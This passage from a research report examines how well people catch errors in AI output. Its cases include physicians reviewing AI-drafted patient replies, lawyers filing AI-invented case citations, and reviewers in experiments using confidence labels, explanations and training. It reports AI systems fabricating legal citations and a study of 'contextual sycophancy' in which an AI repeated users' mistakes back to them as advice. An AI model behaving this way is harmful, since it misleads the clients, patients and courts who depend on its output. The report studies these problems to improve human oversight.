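- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who marked a figure as wrong either did or did not have to type the correct one.
- Workers either could or could not win a bonus of £0.75, which went to the most accurate tenth.

The other seven figures were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong. All the results come from these seven.

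In the study by Beck and colleagues, the accuracy of the first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people judged the rest. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but people in those experiments saw the true answers. Beck and colleagues describe no such feedback, so a worker who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become warier.

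The bonus made little difference either, but it was small. A worker with an average chance of winning it could expect about 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 payment, or less than 4 percent extra. The result is weak evidence about reviewers who could lose a client or harm a patient by missing an error.

People who had to type the correct figure when rejecting one marked fewer figures as wrong, and accepted more wrong ones, than people who only had to mark the error. This fits the idea that people avoid objections that take extra work. But they also rejected fewer right figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other group, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference in accuracy.

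Having to type the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's made people less willing to reject it, but no less accurate overall. The requirement may have discouraged some weak objections, since a person who looks for the right figure may find that the AI's was correct. But it would still do harm in a job where missed errors are much worse than false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group mark the errors and another correct them, so that objecting takes no more effort than accepting.

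### Did the skeptics see more, or only reject more?

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. Their attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The more skeptical half accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones.

Beck and colleagues write that skeptics "detected errors more reliably", which could mean that they were better at telling wrong figures from right ones (higher sensitivity) or only more willing to call any figure wrong (a lower criterion). In this experiment, a lower criterion was enough to raise accuracy because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. A worker who rejected all seven without reading them would have been right on 57 percent, compared with 43 percent for one who accepted them all.

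Two imaginary reviewers both have a sensitivity of 1, but the trusting one has a criterion of 0.2 and the skeptical one a criterion of −0.2.

| | Trusting reviewer | Skeptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures caught | 62% | 76% |
| Right figures rejected | 24% | 38% |
| Accuracy if 4 of 7 figures are wrong | 68% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 1 of 10 figures is wrong | 74% | 63% |

The skeptical reviewer and the other reviewer are equally good at telling right figures from wrong ones, but the skeptic does better in a batch like the experiment's and much worse in one where the AI is usually right. Like this imaginary skeptic, the skeptics in the experiment caught more errors, rejected more right figures and were slightly more accurate than the others. A lower criterion for rejecting figures could therefore explain everything reported about them.

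The two groups may still have differed in sensitivity. Beck and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of mistake separately rather than combining them into a measure of sensitivity. Any such estimate would be rough, because only three of the scored figures were right and one of those confused almost everybody. A better test would give both groups a long batch in which one figure in ten was wrong. If the skeptics were still more accurate, they would have to be better at recognizing errors.

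An organization should be careful about choosing reviewers for their skepticism, because skeptics may only send back more good work. The workers already held their attitudes toward AI, so the skeptics may also have differed in other ways, such as how familiar they were with tables. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those with a favorable view of AI. An organization that recruits online workers without asking about their attitudes will therefore probably get reviewers who lean toward accepting AI output.

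### Doctors' replies to patients

In both of these experiments, reviewers knew exactly which grade or figure to check. A doctor who reads an AI's draft reply to a patient has to consider the whole message, including what the AI left out. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the replies contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

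- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Twenty physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages and missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, PcMED Project's summary of the study. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the problem in a reply about a child. Afterward, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

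Many of these misses happened in drafts that the physicians had edited. For each error, at least 65 percent of physicians missed it, but no more than 45 percent sent the draft unchanged, so at least a fifth changed something else and left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists the amount of editing as a common measure in research on these drafts. That measure shows that a physician changed the text, but the changes may only be to its tone.

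The study had only 20 physicians and four errors, so the exact miss rate is uncertain. The physicians may also have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk. The summaries don't include how often physicians made sound drafts worse, so we can't separate sensitivity from criterion. However, 22 percent of the drafts had errors, a much higher share than in most of the visual search studies with rare targets. If real drafts have fewer errors, physicians may need even more evidence before they suspect an error.

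Records from working clinics suggest the opposite problem, that clinicians use few of the replies AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City between October 2023 and August 2024. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4 percent. The system generated a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that received no response. Use was also low in other pilots, and the scoping review reports that nearly all the drafts needed editing and that they did not consistently save time.

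Doctors who rarely use AI drafts may be responding sensibly to poor drafts. Suppose reading a draft takes one minute, writing a reply takes three, and a doctor can use one draft in five. Reading five drafts takes five minutes and saves at most three minutes of writing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The study concluded that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies.

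The simulation and the clinic records are compatible, because doctors can ignore most drafts and still miss errors in the ones they use. If they choose the drafts that sound best, ignoring the rest may do very little to protect patients, since a draft that omits something can still sound good. To find out, researchers would have to check the replies doctors sent for errors, counting those based on an AI draft separately from those written from scratch.

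### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers reviewing an AI-written brief have an unusually easy check, since anyone can look up whether the cases it cites exist. Yet invented cases keep reaching judges. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

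Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90 percent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, the total had roughly tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company.

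More people use AI, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases, so the increase doesn't mean that lawyers have become three times as careless. The database covers only filings that led to a court decision, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no such errors or had errors that no one noticed. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who may have no one to review their work.

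Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent and well-resourced Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings on April 9, 2026. The motion contained invented citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Opposing lawyers raised the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported that the co-head of the firm's restructuring group apologized to the judge in a letter on April 18. The firm admitted that its standard review process had missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

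The firm had already trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to the letter quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and failing to verify its output violated firm policy. The training may have prevented other errors, but a rule to verify everything doesn't assign anyone to look up each citation or set aside time to do it before an emergency filing.

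Looking up citations is almost certainly worth the time. Suppose it takes two minutes to confirm that a case exists and 600 minutes to fix the problems caused by an invented one. Checking then saves time on average if more than one citation in 300 is invented. If one in 200 is invented, a brief with 30 citations has a 14 percent chance of containing at least one invented case, and checking them all takes an hour.

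When several people handle a brief, each may still skip the lookup because they assume someone else has checked the citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with false authorities generated by AI. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

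It is also harder to check whether a case supports the claim in a brief than whether the case exists. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. A lawyer has to read the decision to catch that kind of error, which takes far longer than looking up its name. A tool that confirms every citation could make matters worse if lawyers took the confirmation as proof that the argument was sound.

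### Posts that software removes

On social media, people often review an automated decision only after it has taken effect. In 2021, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Facebook's and Instagram's rulings on posts, ruled on a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. An automated system had removed the post because its photographs showed nipples, although Facebook's rules allowed such images to raise awareness of the disease. Facebook restored the post after the Board selected the case. The Board attributed the mistake partly to a lack of proper human oversight.

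To judge the post, a reviewer had to see that the photographs showed nipples, read the Portuguese text, and apply an exception to the rule. This is more like a doctor's task than a citation check, because the reviewer has to notice context that the system missed.

The share of these decisions that human reviewers reverse on appeal is a poor measure of the system's error rate. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 30 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 70 of the other 900, and reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they will reverse 30 percent of the decisions they see, although only 10 percent of all the removals were mistakes. The other 70 wrongly removed posts will stay down. Appeals against removals also provide no information about harmful posts that the software left up. The Board recommended that the company continuously audit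 a representative sample of automated removals, which would reveal mistakes that no one had appealed.

### What the check requires

The emissions experiment provides the best comparison of different kinds of check, because the same people did all of them. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, where the AI's figure did not appear in the table. They caught about 77 percent when the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31 percent when they had to apply the definitions of the emissions categories to see that a figure was wrong, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

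The workers' weak grasp of the rules also led them to reject correct output. Recognizing that one figure was correct required knowing two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of workers accepted it. These workers needed to know the rules better rather than be more or less skeptical.

At least 65 percent of the physicians also missed the misspelled drug name, though a doctor can recognize that error without looking anything up. Their results therefore don't fit neatly with the idea that people catch errors they can look up and miss those that require judgment. One possible reason is that the workers had a specific question about one figure, while the physicians had to check the whole message for any kind of error. The physicians also saw a smaller share of faulty outputs, and the message about the child may have drawn their attention away from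 spelling. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving two groups of doctors the same drafts and asking only one group to check every drug name.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing in the draft prompts the reviewer to look for them. Linking each claim to its source would help a lawyer verify a citation or an analyst verify a figure, but it wouldn't reveal a missing warning. To notice that, the reviewer has to know from the patient's message what a good reply would contain. A doctor could confirm every sentence about stomach viruses in the reply about the child and still send advice that might lead to the child's death.

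## Which displays and procedures help reviewers tell good output from bad?

Besides linked sources, designers have tried remedies such as confidence scores, explanations, forced pauses and second opinions. Experiments often test whether these lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but people can do that by rejecting more of everything. A remedy raises sensitivity only if it widens the gap between how often people accept correct output and how often they accept wrong output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies a similar rule to its tests, in which a skilled candidate has to catch errors and leave correct content alone.

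People could get much better at telling good AI output from bad. *Beyond AI advice* analyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. That is a sensitivity of about 0.4, compared with 2.85 for Ana.

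### Confidence scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label fit the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice), was misleading on seven, and was "medium" on the other five.

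Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's initial answers when the label fit (95% interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points when it was misleading (0 to 4). With misleading labels, people more often gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice, and much more often kept a wrong answer despite right advice.

The participants trusted the labels, even though high and low labels were misleading almost as often as they were helpful. A confidence display can therefore help reviewers tell good output from bad only as well as the AI's confidence distinguishes them. The experiment doesn't show whether labels are better than no labels, because everyone saw them. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with helpful labels may have been easier to correct.

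Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but those labels perfectly predicted which advice was right. Calibrated confidence is usually less informative than that, since a calibrated AI should still be wrong one time in ten when it is 90 percent confident. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to a best case than to what a well-calibrated product would achieve.

Calibration is also not enough to help a reviewer choose what to check. An AI that reports 80 percent confidence in every answer and is right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

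Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 70 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time but has uninformative confidence scores, the reviewer may do no better than accepting every answer, which gives 80 percent accuracy. Another AI is right only 75 percent of the time, but it marks 60 percent of its answers as confident, and 95 percent of those are right. If the reviewer accepts those and answers the remaining questions alone, 85 percent of the final answers are right. This assumes that the reviewer is still right 70 percent of the time on the remaining questions, which may be harder than average.

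The scores don't have to be precise. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, three coarse levels worked about as well as exact probabilities.

### Expressing doubt in the text

Language models can also express confidence in words, and people respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent with "I'm completely sure it's". If a model hedges its right answers as often as its wrong ones, people will discard both.

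*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and could improve accuracy. People also took longer and had less confidence in the system. Getting the model to express doubt about the right things remains difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reliable uncertainty estimates were harder to compute for language models than for earlier systems that predicted a single label.

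Some interfaces highlight words to which the model assigned a low probability when it wrote them. Passi and colleagues report that such highlights more than doubled people's accuracy when they used a language model to research cars, especially when the model had made an error. In a coding experiment, the same kind of highlight didn't help. A low probability means that a word was hard to predict, not that it is wrong. A model may split its probability between two equally good variable names but assign a high probability to a faulty condition. When the highlights instead marked code that a programmer would probably need to edit, people finished faster, made more targeted edits and produced code that did better on tests.

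*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to how AI advice is presented in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. One group saw the plain advice. Each of the other three groups saw one change: a reminder to verify the advice, highlights on uncertain words, or the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance.

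That result is unsurprising for the reminder, because the same sentence appeared under every answer and so didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It also couldn't lead people to much new evidence, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that a search engine couldn't answer. The reminder might be more useful to an editor who can open the original report.

### Why explanations often fail

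*Beyond AI advice* examined 16 experimental conditions in which AI advice came with explanations and found no clear overall improvement in how well people told right advice from wrong. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people notice bad reasoning, but an explanation can make an answer look more competent whether or not it is right. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and a careful reader may reject a right answer because the AI gave a bad reason for it.

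*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested two kinds of explanation and found that neither changed how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence averaged about 5.8 when the AI was right and 5.7 when it was wrong, so it would have been a poor guide to which decisions needed a second look.

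*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check, but if the AI draws the path, they only have to see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted biography can confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighting the cheerful words in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to pan the film.

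On this account, an explanation has to give the reviewer something to check, but it need not describe how the AI reached its answer. What the reviewer needs depends on the question. A drawn path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the reviewer needs the shortest path to each.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, people who saw explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people working alone. In three they did, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations were useful in the other five, the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that they let people verify the AI's answer. The match is striking, but they made that judgment after the results were public, so a new experiment is a better test.

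### When people use an explanation

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes five experiments in which 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze.

In small and medium mazes, showing people a drawn path did not measurably change how often they accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve by hand, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

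These results fit Lijo's search model. They also suggest that the bonus in the emissions experiment may have made little difference because it was so small.

In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and people accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw that version, and the design was unusually favorable because the AI's path visibly crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer doesn't always contain a visible mistake.

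Experiments with language models also suggest that helping people verify an answer works better than explaining it to them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, though inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, which few other remedies have done.

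Passi and colleagues describe two other ways to provide evidence. In one study, people who saw relevant background facts agreed with 47 percent of wrong answers, while people who didn't see them agreed with 61 percent. But the facts made people more confident in their own judgments even when the facts were wrong. In a fact-checking study, showing people the case for and against each claim improved accuracy by about 20 percent when a one-sided explanation was wrong.

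### Making people think first

Designers can also delay the AI's answer instead of adding information. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call such procedures cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Results for these three procedures did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

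| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedures | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

With forcing, people followed fewer wrong suggestions but were no more accurate overall, so they must have been less accurate when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people accepted about 72 percent of right suggestions without forcing and 67 percent with it. Sensitivity would then have risen from about 0.2 to 0.5. But if rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as right only when the person's replacement is also right, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 0.4 with or without forcing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forcing changes the criterion,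 but weak evidence that it raises sensitivity.

Even so, forcing can be worthwhile when a miss wastes a lot of time. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong and a 30-second wait on each output changes acceptance as it did for the choice of ingredient. The waits take 50 minutes in total, prevent 1.6 misses and add 4.5 false alarms. If a miss wastes 600 minutes and a false alarm 20, preventing the misses saves 960 minutes, while the waits and added false alarms take 140. If a miss wastes only 60 minutes, the saving falls to 96 minutes, which is less than the 140 spent. A wait at least adds the same time whether the reviewer accepts or rejects, whereas having to type a correction makes only rejection harder.

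With forcing, people who enjoy demanding thinking made the right replacement in 11 percent of cases where the AI was wrong, up from 2 percent without it. For other people, the figure rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. Yet the people who enjoy demanding thinking trusted and liked the forcing procedures less. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they trusted and liked least. An organization that picks the review tool its reviewers like most may therefore let more errors through.

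Other results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the remedies with positive effects, but several other remedies had neutral or negative effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. Answering before seeing the AI's answer is also impractical for large jobs such as long code changes.

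### A second person

*Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which nobody judges the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie, which makes the procedure in effect a majority vote among two people and an AI. The researchers simulated it by combining answers people had already given without AI help.

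In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, with an overall advantage of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

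The researchers attribute the gain partly to people being bad at telling right advice from wrong. But the tiebreakers were hardly better at it. They sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a sensitivity of about 0.5, compared with 0.4 for people who saw the advice. By these pooled figures, most of the gain came from accepting the AI's answer more often. Accepting more answers helps if all errors are equally bad, but it could be dangerous where a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm.

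The tiebreaker's ability also matters. In one dataset of hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51 percent of the time, and the procedure did worse than some kinds of explained advice. With a strong performer as tiebreaker, the procedure beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's ability. A senior doctor could therefore spend their time on cases where a junior colleague and the AI disagree, but the junior colleague would still have to diagnose every case.

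### When two AIs agree

Asking a second AI is cheaper than asking a second person. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied trivia matches between teams of experienced players. The 23 players could choose from 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Always choosing the better AI answer, which requires knowing the truth, would have given 77.6 percent. Teams missed helpful AI advice on 3.9 percent of opportunities and were misled in 1.7 percent of cases where they had been right. Both rates are very low, perhaps because experts can often recognize an answer they couldn't recall. The question writers also aimed for questions on which people and AIs had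 different weaknesses, which favors teamwork.

The 1.7 percent leaves out cases where a team did not already have the right answer. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer or little confidence in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. The AI was right in 73.4 percent of those cases. The other answers were wrong, though accepting them was often reasonable for a team with no better idea.

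Agreement was the cue teams used most, accounting for 54.8 percent of the decisions in which they revised an answer with AI help. But when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10 percent of the time. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take available correct advice 64.5 percent of the time.

Gor and colleagues also report that teams were right every time they followed an answer on which both AIs agreed. But they excluded cases in which the team and both AIs were all wrong. The result is also hard to reconcile with the cases in which agreement misled a team.

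Agreement between AIs is stronger evidence that an answer is right when they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94 percent of the time. If one is wrong in 60 percent of the cases where the other is wrong, that figure falls to 86 percent. Two copies of the same model may agree almost always, so a reviewer learns very little from their agreement.

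Confidence scores did not help settle disagreements. Asked which element is halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93 percent confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. The AIs came from different developers, and their scores were not on a common scale. In the few decisions where teams relied on confidence, they were right 52.3 percent of the time.

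Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also favored explanations with superficial features such as quotations, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. The matches were not a controlled experiment on explanations, so the AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

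### Comparing the remedies

Few of the experiments behind this table measured both misses and false alarms in the same way, and hardly any involved people reviewing long pieces of work as part of their job.

| Remedy | Misses | False alarms | Time cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | Fewer if informative, more if misleading | Fewer if informative, more if misleading | Very low | Moderate, but the main experiment had no group without labels |
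| Doubt expressed in words | Fewer | More if the AI also hedges right answers | Some extra time | Moderate |
| Highlights on doubtful passages | Fewer in a search task, no benefit in coding | Unclear | Low, and can save time | Mixed |
| The same reminder on every answer | Fewer | Probably more | Very low | One experiment with 400 people |
| Explanations of the AI's reasoning | Often more | Often fewer | Reading time | Strong that they often fail |
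| Linked sources | Fewer | Fewer | Time to open and read them | Promising, but few tests |
| Answering first or waiting | Fewer | Probably slightly more | From 30 seconds to the whole task | Mixed |
| Separate answers and a human tiebreaker | More | Fewer | A full human answer, and often two | Ten datasets, but simulated |
| Agreement between AIs | More when they share errors | Fewer when they agree on a right answer | Low for the reviewer | Weak, from one set of matches |

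## Can training and testing keep reviewers accurate?

Besides improving displays and procedures, an organization can try to improve reviewers' own habits and skills by teaching them about AI's mistakes or having them practice finding some. It can also measure their accuracy by planting errors. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Most of the newer evidence on lessons about AI supports that conclusion. Practice has worked better, although practice on one kind of failure does little to help reviewers catch another.

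### Lessons about AI's mistakes

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian high school seniors on eight math puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's worked answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with pictures of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a short general introduction.

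| | General introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in the first row could easily be chance, but the one in the second row is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.025). Students who had read the text accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Based on these averages, their sensitivity was about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the others. With so few students, this doesn't prove the text made anyone worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but there is no sign that it made them better.

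Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because an aversion should have reduced overreliance too. But overreliance did fall by seven points, and the study is too small to show whether the true fall was zero, seven or twenty points. A simple shift in the criterion could therefore still explain the result.

The text also didn't lead students to take longer over their decisions. Across both groups, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times, but found the right answer themselves in only 22 of those cases.

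Other attempts to make people warier have also had disappointing results. Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate as the experiment went on. Telling people to be skeptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's university summary, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

People with much longer training are also vulnerable to AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy program worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did. Those whose AI advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free advice. Every physician had taken the program, so the trial can't show whether they would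 have done even worse without it.

Some results are more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching practical skills for handling the model's answers as well as facts about how AI works.

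Teaching users how to prompt an AI can matter as much as teaching them to be skeptical of it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied conversations in which the AI picked up users' mistakes and repeated them as advice. A lesson in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking directly, which improved its advice, but users' errors still ended up in its answers. Reviewers run the same risk when they tell an AI what they think of a draft before asking for its opinion.

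### Meeting the errors

People can work with a faulty AI for a long time without learning that it is faulty. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

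When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always right did no better than the one that was always wrong, persuading them 38 percent of the time compared with 48 percent. The instructions had warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically, but this didn't substitute for feedback.

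Even feedback had limits. In the first experiment, participants had four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time, and they found this out after each one. In the fifth conversation, about a question they had been unsure of, the assistant still persuaded 61 percent of them.

Reviewers at work are usually closer to the group without feedback. An editor who has approved a thousand AI summaries has come across many errors, but learned nothing from the ones they missed unless somebody later found those errors and reported back. A reviewer can therefore have years of experience and still have a poor idea of how often the AI is wrong.

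Training can expose people to failures and make clear that they are failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training, and the researchers told these students how many faults they had detected.

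In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults, then missed two and misdiagnosed one. The table covers the 23 students who followed the instructions.

| | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

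A warning alone did very little, since four in five of the warned students overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training checked system readings more often while it was silent, 19 times a minute instead of 14. The warned group nearly caught up by the second missed fault, probably because they had learned the same lesson from the first, though in a real control room they would have learned it from an actual emergency.

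The training helped with new faults that the aid failed to report, but not with wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment, from 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more closely when the aid reported no fault.

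This narrowness has an advantage, because students who met a failure became more careful about the function that had failed, whereas the AI-literacy text seems to have made its readers reject more of everything. But it also means training has to include every important kind of failure. A doctor who has practiced finding wrong drug names in AI-drafted replies may be no better at noticing that a reply leaves out an urgent warning.

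In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with the same simulation, giving 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Of the students who had already seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis, 4.5 percent followed this one, compared with 20.4 percent of the others. The earlier failure also made people check more of the relevant readings, and this effect lasted through two hours of work without measurably slowing them down. It made no significant difference whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row before it failed.

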